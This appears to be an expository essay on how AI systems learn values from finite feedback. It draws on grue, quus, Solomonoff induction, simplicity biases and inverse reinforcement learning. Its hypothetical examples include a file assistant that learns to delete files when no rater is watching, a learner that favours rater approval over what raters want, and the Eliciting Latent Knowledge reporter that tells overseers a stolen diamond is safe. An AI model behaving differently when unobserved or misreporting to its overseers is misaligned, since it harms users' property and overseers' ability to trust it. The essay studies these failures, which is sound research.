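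Scorzato doubts that we can use natural kinds to choose between theories. He finds it very hard to explain why quarks are a more natural kind than many grue-like inventions, except by saying that quarks appear in the best theories of physics. Anyone who gives that explanation can't then use naturalness to pick the theories. It is also easy to write an implausible theory entirely in terms of natural kinds, by stating a crude law and adding a long list of exceptions. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy placed the problem among those that successful AI must evade rather than solve.

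Natural selection gives us less reason to trust our sense of *moral* similarity. It favours accuracy about berries, because a creature that can't tell ripe ones from poisonous ones is likely to die. But a habit of treating strangers as a different kind from neighbours could spread because it helped those who had it, even if it was unfair. Requested deletions don't share a physical nature either, since the user may have made one request by speaking, another with a click, and a third through a standing instruction she gave last year.

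Still, a value learner may not need a natural kind. A chemist's categories have to match the behaviour of copper, which doesn't depend on what people think. But if an assistant's task is to extend "permitted" to new cases as its users would, their sense of similarity is part of what it is trying to match. That sense can then be a good guide even where no natural kind underlies it. Whether the users' sense of similarity is a good one is a separate question.

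David Lewis located the difference in the properties themselves. On a generous view, there is a property for every collection of things, however oddly assembled. Lewis objected that properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*). He proposed that a few properties are *natural* and that others are more or less natural by comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* illustrates the contrast with pairs: being green and being grue; being electrically charged and being electrically charged but not part of a fish; being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules and being a cappuccino.

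If Lewis is right, people who grew up with "grue" started from the wrong words. That would be a reason to prefer "green" that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, but we would still need a way to recognise natural properties. Goodman had already said that he could identify "qualitative" words only by asking whether they behaved well in induction, and the same worry applies to natural properties. Some philosophers have also tried to do without natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) develops versions of Lewis's accounts of causation, counterfactuals and reference that avoid them.

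Value words are more like "cappuccino" than "carbon dioxide", which names a physically natural category. They may still be useful for induction, since a person can learn from a few cups that cappuccinos keep her awake. But a preference for physically natural categories could mislead a learner. A bribe and a gift may consist of the same banknotes in the same envelope, and a learner that grouped cases by their physical properties would put them together. A moral realist might reply that wrongness is itself a natural property. The learner would then have a target that doesn't depend on vocabulary, but it would still have to find that target from a finite set of approvals and rejections.

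### Regions in a quality space

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test for natural properties. He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or weight, so that similar things lie close together. He suggests that a natural property occupies a *convex* region, which means that anything between two members is also a member. For example, if two shades are green, every shade between them is green too.

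Grue fails this test because a stone that lies between two grue stones may not be grue. Stones can be placed in a space with two dimensions, the wavelength of a stone's colour and the date when someone first examines it. A green stone at 530 nanometres, first examined a day before t, is grue. So is a blue stone at 470 nanometres, first examined nine days after t. A stone a fifth of the way along the line from the green stone to the blue one has a colour of 518 nanometres and is first examined a day after t. That stone isn't grue, because it is green and was first examined after t.

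Someone raised on "grue" could draw a different space, with grue and bleen hues along one axis, and then green would be the broken region. Convexity only helps if there is a reason to prefer one set of dimensions, and Scorzato looks for that reason in measurement. He postulates that a single direct measurement always gives a central value and one convex region of error around it. A thermometer reading can be "20 degrees, give or take one" but not "either 20 or 30 degrees, give or take one", although a calculation from several readings might give that result.

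Suppose a gemmologist first examines a green emerald at almost exactly t, with a clock accurate to within a minute. In ordinary terms, her result is one small range of colours and times, set by the margin of error on each. In the language of grue and bleen, that range splits in two, because the stone is grue if she examined it just before t and bleen if she examined it just after. A speaker of that language could report one large range that covers both parts and claim to have measured grue directly, but the measurement would be less precise. Long after t, it is often impossible to tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen, because that depends on when someone first examined it, and often nobody has kept a record.

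Scorzato doesn't think convexity is enough. It is too strict for science, which relies on things that can't be measured at all, such as the wave function of a quark. It is also too lenient, because it permits the crude law with a long list of exceptions. He therefore combines it with a measure of how complex a theory's assumptions are. Such measures normally depend on the language the theory is written in, so he tries to limit this by comparing only formulations that keep the same measurements at the same precision.

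He illustrates this with the German joke that the city of Bielefeld doesn't exist. Someone who believes the city doesn't exist has to assume that people rarely lie, except for those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who always do. If we define "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived there, the believer's assumption shrinks to "Ξ-people rarely lie", which is as short as the ordinary assumption that people rarely lie. But to benefit from the new word, the believer has to use it instead of "people" throughout history and science. Every survey would have to ask whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, which existing surveys don't do.

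"Cleared" and "vetted" would have a similar problem. To use them generally in place of "requested", people would need to know for every request whether a rater was watching, which ordinary records don't show. This is a better reason to prefer "requested" than the other words seeming odd. It is weaker in the file example, because one of the four features given there is whether a rater sees the case. All four features are also yes-or-no, so convexity does little to favor one word over another.

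For richer value words, it isn't clear what would count as a direct measurement. Only somebody's judgement can determine whether a remark is respectful, and the remarks judged respectful may not form a convex region. A joke between old friends may be respectful, and so may a formal apology between strangers, while a half-joking apology to an acquaintance, which falls between the two, offends. Scorzato tests his account against choices between theories that scientists no longer dispute, and he does not claim that the favoured theories will succeed in future. Ethics has fewer undisputed choices to test against, and the example of "property" shows that wide agreement in ethics can be badly wrong.

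### Plus and quus

In Goodman's puzzle nobody doubts what the words mean. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a problem about meaning itself, which Dorst sets out alongside Goodman's. Suppose a woman has never added any number as large as 57. Asked for the sum of 68 and 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that this doesn't fit what she has always meant by "plus". She meant *quus*, he says, which works as follows:

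x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If he is right, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions, so she has to find some other fact about her past to show that she meant plus.

She might say that she told herself to go on in the same way as in her examples, but someone who meant quus could have said that too. Or she might say that her rule was to count out x marbles into one heap and y into another, push the heaps together, and count the result. The sceptic replies that she has only ever applied the word "count" to a finite number of heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, either of which had 57 or more items. In that case, the answer is 5. Any further rule she offers will contain words that he can reinterpret in the same way.

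Kripke didn't think her dispositions would settle what she means by "plus" either. Some numbers are too large for her ever to add, and she may be disposed to get the answer wrong for some smaller ones. If she tends to forget to carry a digit, we say she means plus and makes mistakes, even though her likely answers would fit some other function perfectly.

Goodman asks what to predict, whereas Kripke asks what somebody meant. A gemmologist can know what "green" and "grue" mean and still not know what colour the next emerald will be. The woman and the sceptic agree about the arithmetic, including the value of 68 quus 57, but disagree about which function she had in mind. New evidence therefore helps less with Kripke's problem. Examining an emerald after t will count against at least one of the two generalisations, but if the woman says 125 again tomorrow, the sceptic can say she has changed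 what she means.

The two problems are connected through Goodman's theory of entrenchment, which assumes that past speakers projected green rather than grue. But before t, they would have applied the word "green" to the same examined stones if they had meant grue. Dorst argues that facts about which predicates are entrenched are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature. If so, Goodman's own reasoning undermines his solution and leaves his followers with a problem much like Kripke's.

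Lewis's natural properties suggest another solution. On this view, a person means the most natural of the meanings that fit her use of a word, and plus is more natural than quus. Philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism* and often sum it up as "meaning = use plus naturalness", though *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* treats even an improved version of that slogan as a fallible heuristic. Naturalness helps less with "permitted" than with "plus", for the same reason that it couldn't separate bribes from gifts.

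The file assistant faces both problems. It has to predict whether the raters would object to the loss of a colleague's file if they found out, and it has to interpret their instructions. Suppose the raters begin to worry about the loophole and add the written instruction "Do the same when nobody is looking." A learner that has settled on the request rule will interpret this as they intended. But a learner that has settled on the loophole rule will take "the same" to mean deleting whatever is cleared, because that is what it has been doing. The raters could instead write "only what the user asked for," but a sceptic as stubborn as Kripke's could then question what "asked for" had meant in the finite number of cases where people had used it.

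People nevertheless understand such instructions nearly all the time, and Kripke's argument gives no reason to expect that to change. But a learner that understands them is relying on something besides the examples and the wording.

### What an answer would have to provide

One kind of answer would give a reason, independent of the chosen vocabulary, for preferring some similarities over others. A proposed reason fails if it favours the rival hypothesis once translated into the rival language. Carnap's ban on mentioning times fails in this way, and so does a preference for the rule with fewer words. Lewis's naturalness passes, but it doesn't come with a method for finding out which properties are natural. Scorzato's appeal to measurement goes further towards providing one, at least for things that instruments can measure.

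The alternative is to explain why dependence on a vocabulary is acceptable. This is easier to justify for a value learner than for a gemmologist, because what a user wants done with her files depends partly on the distinctions she draws, while the colour of the next emerald doesn't depend on the words people use for it. If the user thinks in terms of asking and owning, a rule in those terms is more likely to match what she would say.

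Such an account would have to specify whose vocabulary counts, because two raters can agree on every case so far and still mean different things by "harmful". It would also have to explain how the learner picks up the vocabulary from a finite number of uses. The philosopher John McDowell doubted that an outsider to the values could do this. Finally, the account would have to let people revise their words, as they did with "property". Goodman's method of adjusting rules and particular judgements to each other allows for revision, and John Rawls later applied it to ethics and called it *reflective equilibrium*. For example, a user who realises that her rule would let the assistant delete a folder she shares with a colleague can amend the rule. But she can do this only for cases that she or somebody else thinks of, so she too is working from a finite number of examples.

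## Is a preference for simple explanations enough?

When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as *Occam's razor*. In the file example, the request rule looks simpler than the loophole rule, which adds a clause about raters. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have had an exact definition of simplicity and a theorem about how well a learner that prefers simplicity will do.

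### Measuring simplicity by the length of a program

The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given language. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare a string of a million 1s with a record of a million coin tosses. The string has a very short description ("one million ones"), but the record probably needs about a million bits because it has no pattern to exploit. The description length of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that computes its verdicts.

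Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a prior in 1964. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. A hypothesis's weight is the total weight of all the programs that compute it, and the shortest usually contributes most. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* equivalently defines this weight as the probability that a computer would produce the object if fair coin tosses chose each bit of its program.

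A toy language shows how this works for files. It has eight words: *asked*, *owned*, *reversible*, *seen*, *and*, *or*, *not* and *end*. Each word takes three bits, which is enough to pick one out of eight.

| Rule | Shortest program | Length | Weight | Share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request rule | asked and owned end | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 98.3% |
| Caution rule | asked and owned and seen end | 18 bits | 1/262,144 | 1.5% |
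| Loophole rule | asked and owned or not seen end | 21 bits | 1/2,097,152 | 0.2% |

All three rules fit the ratings, so the ratings leave these shares unchanged. If these were the only rules, the learner would assign a probability of 0.2 per cent to the claim that it should delete the colleague's file unseen, whereas a learner that treats all rules alike would assign one half. Solomonoff's prior works the same way, but uses a language that can express any program.

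### What the theorem guarantees

Solomonoff's learner predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, and is shown each digit after predicting it. It averages the predictions of all programs, weighting them at first by the prior and adjusting the weights after each digit. Its penalty for each digit is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that digit. The penalty is one bit if that probability was one half, and many bits if the learner was confident in the wrong digit.

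Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the short proof that this learner does well. The probability it gives to a whole sequence is a weighted sum over programs. That sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms, so it is at least w times the probability given by any single program with weight w. Taking logarithms gives

learner's total penalty ≤ program's total penalty + log₂(1/w).

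If the program is ℓ bits long, the last term is ℓ. A rival with a 100-bit program can therefore never get more than 100 bits ahead, however long the sequence is. The bound holds for every sequence, including one chosen by an adversary. This is what people mean when they call the learner competitive with every computable learner "up to a constant".

Putnam's construction, which defeats any computer program that makes predictions, shows that no computer can run this learner exactly. A computer can produce better and better approximations, but Sterkenburg points out that somebody has to decide when to stop improving them and predict. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction also defeats.

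A further problem for value learning is that the theorem limits the total penalty but doesn't determine when the mistakes occur. Lattimore and Hutter make this point about ordinary classification, where a learner gets no more corrections after training ends. The file assistant never gets a correction on the eight unseen kinds of case, so all its mistakes could fall there.

### The choice of language

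The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. This is the *invariance theorem*. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual view that the choice of language matters little, because the theorems in this field hold for every choice. For example, whatever the language, the learner will be nearly certain of another 1 after a long enough run of 1s.

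But the constant can be larger than the full description of the rule being learned. Sterkenburg notes that the lengths of a particular sequence's descriptions in two languages can differ by any amount. A full table of verdicts for the sixteen kinds of case takes only 16 bits, while Lattimore and Hutter put the constants in their own theorems at around 100 to 500. A 100-bit difference in length between two rules changes their relative weight by a factor of about 10^30.

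Suppose the toy language replaces *asked* and *owned* with *cleared* (requested or unseen) and *vetted* (requested or seen). The loophole rule is now "cleared end", which takes 6 bits. The request rule is "cleared and vetted end" and the caution rule is "cleared and seen end", which take 12 bits each. The loophole rule's share rises from 0.2 to 97 per cent, though the ratings are the same. This is Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, with program lengths in place of colour words.

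Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior is a preference for simplicity in some code. Assigning each hypothesis a code word of about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its prior probability, gives the most probable hypotheses the shortest code words. Ebtekar and colleagues add that even among Solomonoff's priors, a suitable choice of language can distribute the weight in any way over the sequences of a given finite length.

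A predictor with a bad language eventually gets corrected, but an agent may not. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions. For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the reward it expects doesn't fall too close to zero. AIXI doesn't explore enough to discover that its prior is bad, so it keeps the bias indefinitely.

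One might exclude such priors by allowing only natural languages, perhaps those with a short interpreter in some reference language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that this only moves the choice to the reference language. Averaging over languages doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the languages themselves and proves that, if this prior includes every universal language, the result is the same family of priors as before.

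Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the learner's success. The proof above requires every program to have some weight, but it works whether or not short programs have more. Mathematicians can also define the same family of priors without fair coin tosses, and the link between weight and length then disappears.

### Two defences of the bias

Lattimore and Hutter accept that favouring short programs is a bias, but call it a universal one because it doesn't favour any style of structured problem over another. They think the alternative, treating all functions as equally likely, is much worse, because a thousand years of blue skies would then be no evidence against a green sky tomorrow.

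A learner can favour simplicity by picking the simplest function that fits its training examples. If the true function has a description length of K bits and the learner has seen m examples, a small fraction of all cases, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/m, ignoring constants. For a 500-bit function and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 10 per cent.

This result needs training cases chosen without any pattern, for instance by tossing a coin. Lattimore and Hutter show why with sixteen cases, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. In the first eight cases, the label is always 0. If a learner sees only those, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong in all eight remaining cases. If the cases are chosen by coin toss instead, the learner will very probably find the right rule.

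The file assistant's training cases resemble the first eight, because one feature determines which cases raters can judge. Suppose the assistant must also learn to display a saved password only when nobody else is looking. Raters judge only the cases in which they are looking, so they always tell it to hide the password. The simplest rule that fits their feedback is to always hide the password, which means the user can never see it.

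Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible a predictor is from the learner's *information vantage point*, meaning all the information the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a compressed file is shorter, and a command that downloads the play is shorter still. For a reader who knows where to find a copy, "Text of Hamlet" is enough. They give Solomonoff's learner access to a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the Web, and count only the length of the additional program it needs. If the store contains a better programming language, the learner can load it with a short command, so the original choice of language matters much less.

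Their main theorem shows that any rival's advantage over this learner is at most the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the learner's store lacks, plus a small constant. They also prove that no short program can create such information, so a rival that does much better must have had some of it in advance.

The straight line f₁(x) = x and the cubic f₂ both fit the examples at 4, 8 and 11. It is easy to write a program that settles on f₁ from the single example that 4 goes to 4. No accessible program picks out f₂ until it is given all three examples, because it would already have to contain information equivalent to the missing ones. This is a reason to prefer f₁ that doesn't depend on earlier successes. The same reasoning helps the file assistant, since any large store of human writing makes "asked" and "owned" easy to refer to, and "cleared" and "vetted" hard.

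The theorem shows only that no realistic alternative would do much better than the learner, which may still be wrong. It also applies only to probabilistic predictions. If the learner has to give a definite answer each time, a sequence built in Putnam's way can make it wrong every time, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such sequences arise naturally. Still, even an assistant that predicts in probabilities has to choose a definite action, such as deleting a file or keeping it.

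Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using the ideal learner to diagnose failures. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If the ideal learner would make the same mistake from the same information, a better algorithm won't help, and the designers need to find out what they know that the learner doesn't. Ebtekar and colleagues also admit that safety training has a grue-like ambiguity. They define "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, every safe answer the system is trained on is also saferous.

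### Does learning theory support Occam's razor?

In 1987, computer scientists introduced the term *Occam algorithm* for a method of finding a hypothesis that fits the examples and isn't too much longer than the true one. They didn't require the shortest hypothesis because finding it can take impractically long. Occam algorithms provably learn, in the "probably approximately correct" sense, from a manageable number of examples, which looks like a mathematical argument for Occam's razor.

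Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that the learning-theory proof often cited for Occam's razor doesn't justify preferring simple hypotheses, because it depends only on how many hypotheses the algorithm considers. The error bound for a finite class, √(ln|F| / 2n), also depends on the number of hypotheses, |F|, and the number of ratings, n, but not on how simple the hypotheses are. With 10,000 ratings, a class of a million rules gives a margin of 0.026, whether they are the million shortest rules or a million chosen at random. Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses and, he claimed, learns just as efficiently.

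Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, since a language can have infinitely many ways to write each one. They add that a small class is useful only if it contains the true rule or a good approximation. Someone who knows nothing about the true rule can't ensure this with a randomly chosen class. But because lengths start at zero, she can begin with the shortest rules and raise the length limit until the class includes the true one.

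This is a practical advantage, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that another way of numbering hypotheses from a lowest value could in principle work equally well. They agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also casts doubt on using Occam's razor to make decisions, and criticizes the word "simplicity" as vague.

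The password example shows the limits of the practical advantage. If the designers raise the length limit until some rule fits the ratings, they will stop at "always hide it". The correct rule is slightly longer, and no rating would give them a reason to continue.

### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Neural networks may have a preference for simplicity even if nobody can justify it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) collected early evidence of this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They rearranged tables of data, on topics such as online clicks and airline delays, as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks preferred the correct labels to random ones, although the rearranged data had no spatial structure.

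Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences generated by formulas of different lengths. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to the simpler sequences, and its larger and better versions showed a stronger preference. Models with random parameters shared the preference, so it can't come entirely from training data. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks do well in so many fields because real data are simple too. Ebtekar and colleagues ask in which language the data are simple, and add that their counting argument already rules out a defence based on past success.

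In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues studied the bias using Boolean functions, which, like the file rules, give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no features. They gave networks random parameters, recorded which function each network computed, and measured the function's complexity with a method from data compression. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions of seven features, so a learner with no bias would almost never choose a particular simple one.

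The networks had a strong bias towards simple functions, which Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe as exponential and about strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. For every ten extra bits needed to describe a function, there are roughly a thousand times as many functions, and each is roughly a thousand times less likely. A network with this bias learns only simple functions well, and these are a tiny fraction of the total, but it doesn't just choose the simplest one.

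For one small type of network, researchers know which language the bias corresponds to. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), Mingard and colleagues proved that the complexity of a two-layer network whose weights can take only three values is equivalent to that of a formula in *disjunctive normal form*, which is a list of "and" clauses joined by "or". The request rule needs one clause with two conditions, the caution rule one clause with three, and the loophole rule two clauses. A network of this type should therefore favour the request rule if its inputs are the four original features. If its inputs included "cleared", the loophole rule would need only one condition.

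A function that is simple for a programmer may not be simple for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a finding that transformers learn the shortest RASP program that fits their training data. RASP is a programming language modelled on a transformer's operations. Transformers also favour functions with low *sensitivity*, meaning that changing one input rarely changes the output. A short program can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, but transformers find this function hard to learn because changing any digit changes the answer.

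*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* also cites an explanation by Hahn and Rofin (2024). Training has trouble reaching the parameter settings that compute sensitive functions because those settings are *sharp*, meaning that small changes to them greatly worsen the network's answers. A network's design can also change its bias. The same review suggests that such a change is probably why Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which in effect learn their own *activation functions* (the non-linear steps inside a network), succeed on physics problems.

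### When the rater's approval is the shorter rule

A preference for simplicity selects the intended rule only if that rule is the shortest one that fits the feedback. The request rule is short because the raters wanted something easy to state, but people often want something more complicated. Suppose the raters want a file deleted if the user asked and owns it, unless it is the only copy, a colleague is using it, or a court has ordered it to be preserved. They judge each deletion from a short report written by the assistant, and every report is accurate during training.

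Suppose a learner writes rules in a language of sixteen words, at four bits each. One of the words is *approved*, meaning that a rater who read the report would approve. The raters have in mind the rule "asked and owned and not only-copy and not in-use and not on-hold end", which is thirteen words, or 52 bits. The rule "approved end" takes 8 bits. Both rules fit every rating, and a prior based on length favours the approval rule by 2^44, or about 18 trillion to one. The rules disagree when a report is wrong. For example, if the report mentions a backup that doesn't exist, a learner following the approval rule deletes the only copy.

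A learner that starts from nothing has no word for "approved", so it would have to describe what raters read and how they judge. Since raters judge by the rule they have in mind, that description would have to include the rule and would be longer than the rule itself. But a language model has already learned a lot about what people approve of, so a short pointer to that knowledge may be enough. It may have an equally short pointer to what the raters want, in which case length hardly distinguishes the two. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that simplicity can't separate a person's values from her errors.

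Mistakes in the ratings can then favor the wrong rule. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 reports are misleading, and the raters approve deletions they would have rejected if they had known the facts. The approval rule predicts all 1,000 ratings. The raters' own rule gets those five wrong, so a program that uses it to reproduce the ratings must also list the exceptions. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five ratings out of a thousand, so the list takes about 43 bits, and the approval rule gains an advantage of about 8 trillion to one. With 10,000 ratings and the same error rate, the list takes about 450 bits, so more ratings of this kind would make a learner that prefers short descriptions even more likely to settle on the approval rule.

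## What does more feedback settle, and what does it leave open?

A learner can infer more about people's values from more feedback if it knows how people turn their values into feedback. For example, it might know that a demonstrator always takes the best available action, or that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Nobody knows this much about real people, who make some kinds of errors that haven't been identified. Even if a learner did, some reward functions would still fit all the feedback equally well, no matter how much there was.

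### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions can explain the behaviour of someone who always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result as a set of inequalities. In every state, the action she takes must lead to at least as much future reward as each action she passes up. If R lists the reward for each state, then for every action a

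(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under her policy, P_a contains the corresponding probabilities under action a, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Any R that satisfies the inequalities explains her behaviour, and there may be infinitely many.

Suppose a thesis file is *at risk* when only one copy exists and *safe* when there is a backup. Each day the user can leave the file as it is or switch it to the other state. She always switches an at-risk file to safe and then leaves it alone. For both states, the inequalities reduce to R(safe) ≥ R(at risk). Rewards of 0 for at risk and 1 for safe satisfy this, but so do 0 and 100, 5 and 6, and 3 and 3. Watching her for another thousand days wouldn't exclude any of them.

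Most of these differences are harmless. Amin and Singh point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, leaves an agent's behavior unchanged in every environment. The pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 100, and 5 and 6 therefore express the same preference on different scales. The pair 3 and 3 describes somebody who doesn't care about the file and happens to back it up. No experiment can rule this out, since an indifferent person might do anything, but observers can usually assume that the person they are watching cares about something.

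More environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity. If the university backs up every thesis overnight, whatever the user does, her behaviour fits any pair of rewards, including a preference for keeping the file at risk. If she uses a machine where the switch works, she will soon show which state she prefers.

With more than two states, an experimenter can also measure how strongly the user prefers one to another, by offering a choice between staying in a middling state and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the user accepts the gamble only when the chance of the worst state is below 30 per cent, the middling state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can design environments freely can run such tests on many states at once. For 1,000 states, the experimenter would need about ten environments to find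 the best state, ten more to find the worst, and another seven to estimate the value of every other state to within a hundredth.

They admit that nobody has this much control over a person's surroundings, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. Using several mazes reduced the error.

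Later work confirms that the variety of environments matters more than the amount of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two mazes with the same kinds of square in different layouts. Feedback from one maze yields a reward function that works in both, but even unlimited feedback from the other may yield one that fails in the first. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as few as two environments can be enough under a standard model of the demonstrator, if her actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

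Observing a user's choices across a wide range of environments may not reveal whether she is unsure what she values or has mixed values. Suppose one user thinks that either only privacy or only convenience matters in handling her files, and considers each equally likely. Another user cares about both equally. If both maximise expected value, they will make the same choices in every environment, as long as the unsure user learns nothing new. But if an assistant discovers an argument for privacy, it should treat the two users differently. It could then find out which user is unsure by giving both the argument and seeing whose choices change.

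### Which ambiguities matter after the environment changes

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue the ambiguities about the reward function that remain under several types of feedback, even with infinite data. They count an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same result.

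| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy demonstrator takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and any change in situations that cannot arise |
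| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | Everything that noisy comparisons leave open, plus the scale of the rewards |

*Potential shaping* gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high Φ and loses it on leaving, so the best actions stay the same in every environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this type of result to continuous settings, where demonstrations again cannot rule out potential shaping or any change to the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches.

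A rater's errors can help the learner. Suppose she compares short stretches of behaviour and errs more often when they are close in value, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Her error rate then shows how far apart their values are, and unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. If she never erred, her comparisons would reveal only how the stretches rank. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors.

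Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action is more dangerous than potential shaping. Suppose the user can now protect her thesis only with a backup program that works half the time, and she runs it whenever the file is at risk. A sensible reward function gives 10 for a backup that works and 0 for one that fails. A perverse one gives −10 for a backup that works and 20 for one that fails. Under both functions, doing nothing gets 0 and an attempt is worth 5 on average, so no demonstration can distinguish them. If an update then makes the program work nine times in ten, an attempt is worth 9 on average under the sensible function and −7 under the perverse one, so an assistant that had learned the perverse function would stop making backups.

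Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change. For any average rewards assigned to the affected actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits all the old demonstrations. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on how an action turns out. A designer could forbid that, but the assistant would then have to score an attempted backup the same whether or not it worked. A better option would be to ask the user to compare a backup that worked with one that failed, which would immediately expose the perverse function.

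Comparisons have their own gap, because they don't cover situations that can't arise where people give the feedback. The file assistant's unseen deletions are one example. Skalse and colleagues note that if a system later works mostly in such situations, its learned reward function will depend mainly on its inductive bias.

Designers therefore need a way to choose among the reward functions that fit. Ng and Russell suggested the one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours zero reward in most states. Other methods make rewards depend only on the state, which often helps the rewards carry over to new environments. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that there is generally no consensus on how to choose.

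An observer may also be unsure what the agent believes about its surroundings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions the agent might take after its environment shifts, given this wider uncertainty. Mistaken beliefs matter just as much when the rater holds them.

### "Good" and "the rater would judge it good"

In the file example, mistaken ratings favoured the approval rule, about what raters would judge good, over the intended rule, about what is good. Correct ratings can't undo this, because they fit both rules equally well. A learner that allows for raters' mistakes needn't count those mistakes against the intended rule. But if raters judged every case in the training data, no rating will favour the intended rule over the approval rule. Trainers could use only cases that raters are sure to judge correctly, but the two rules would still disagree about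 the hard cases, where people would most like help.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a version of this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show. To do this well, it may need an internal record of what is happening in the vault, including things the camera doesn't show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, this record may show that the diamond is gone, even though the video looks normal.

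The trainers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which finds the answer in the predictor's internal state. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree on every case where people get the answer right. When the picture is in front of the lens, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

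More cases of the same sort won't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, and harder ones may favor the simulator. If the trainers include a theft they failed to notice, they will mark the simulator right and the translator wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu sought a method that would work even in the worst case. They considered a series of training strategies, found ways each might still produce a human simulator, and left the problem open. They did not claim that ordinary training usually produces one.

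### Modelling the rater's beliefs

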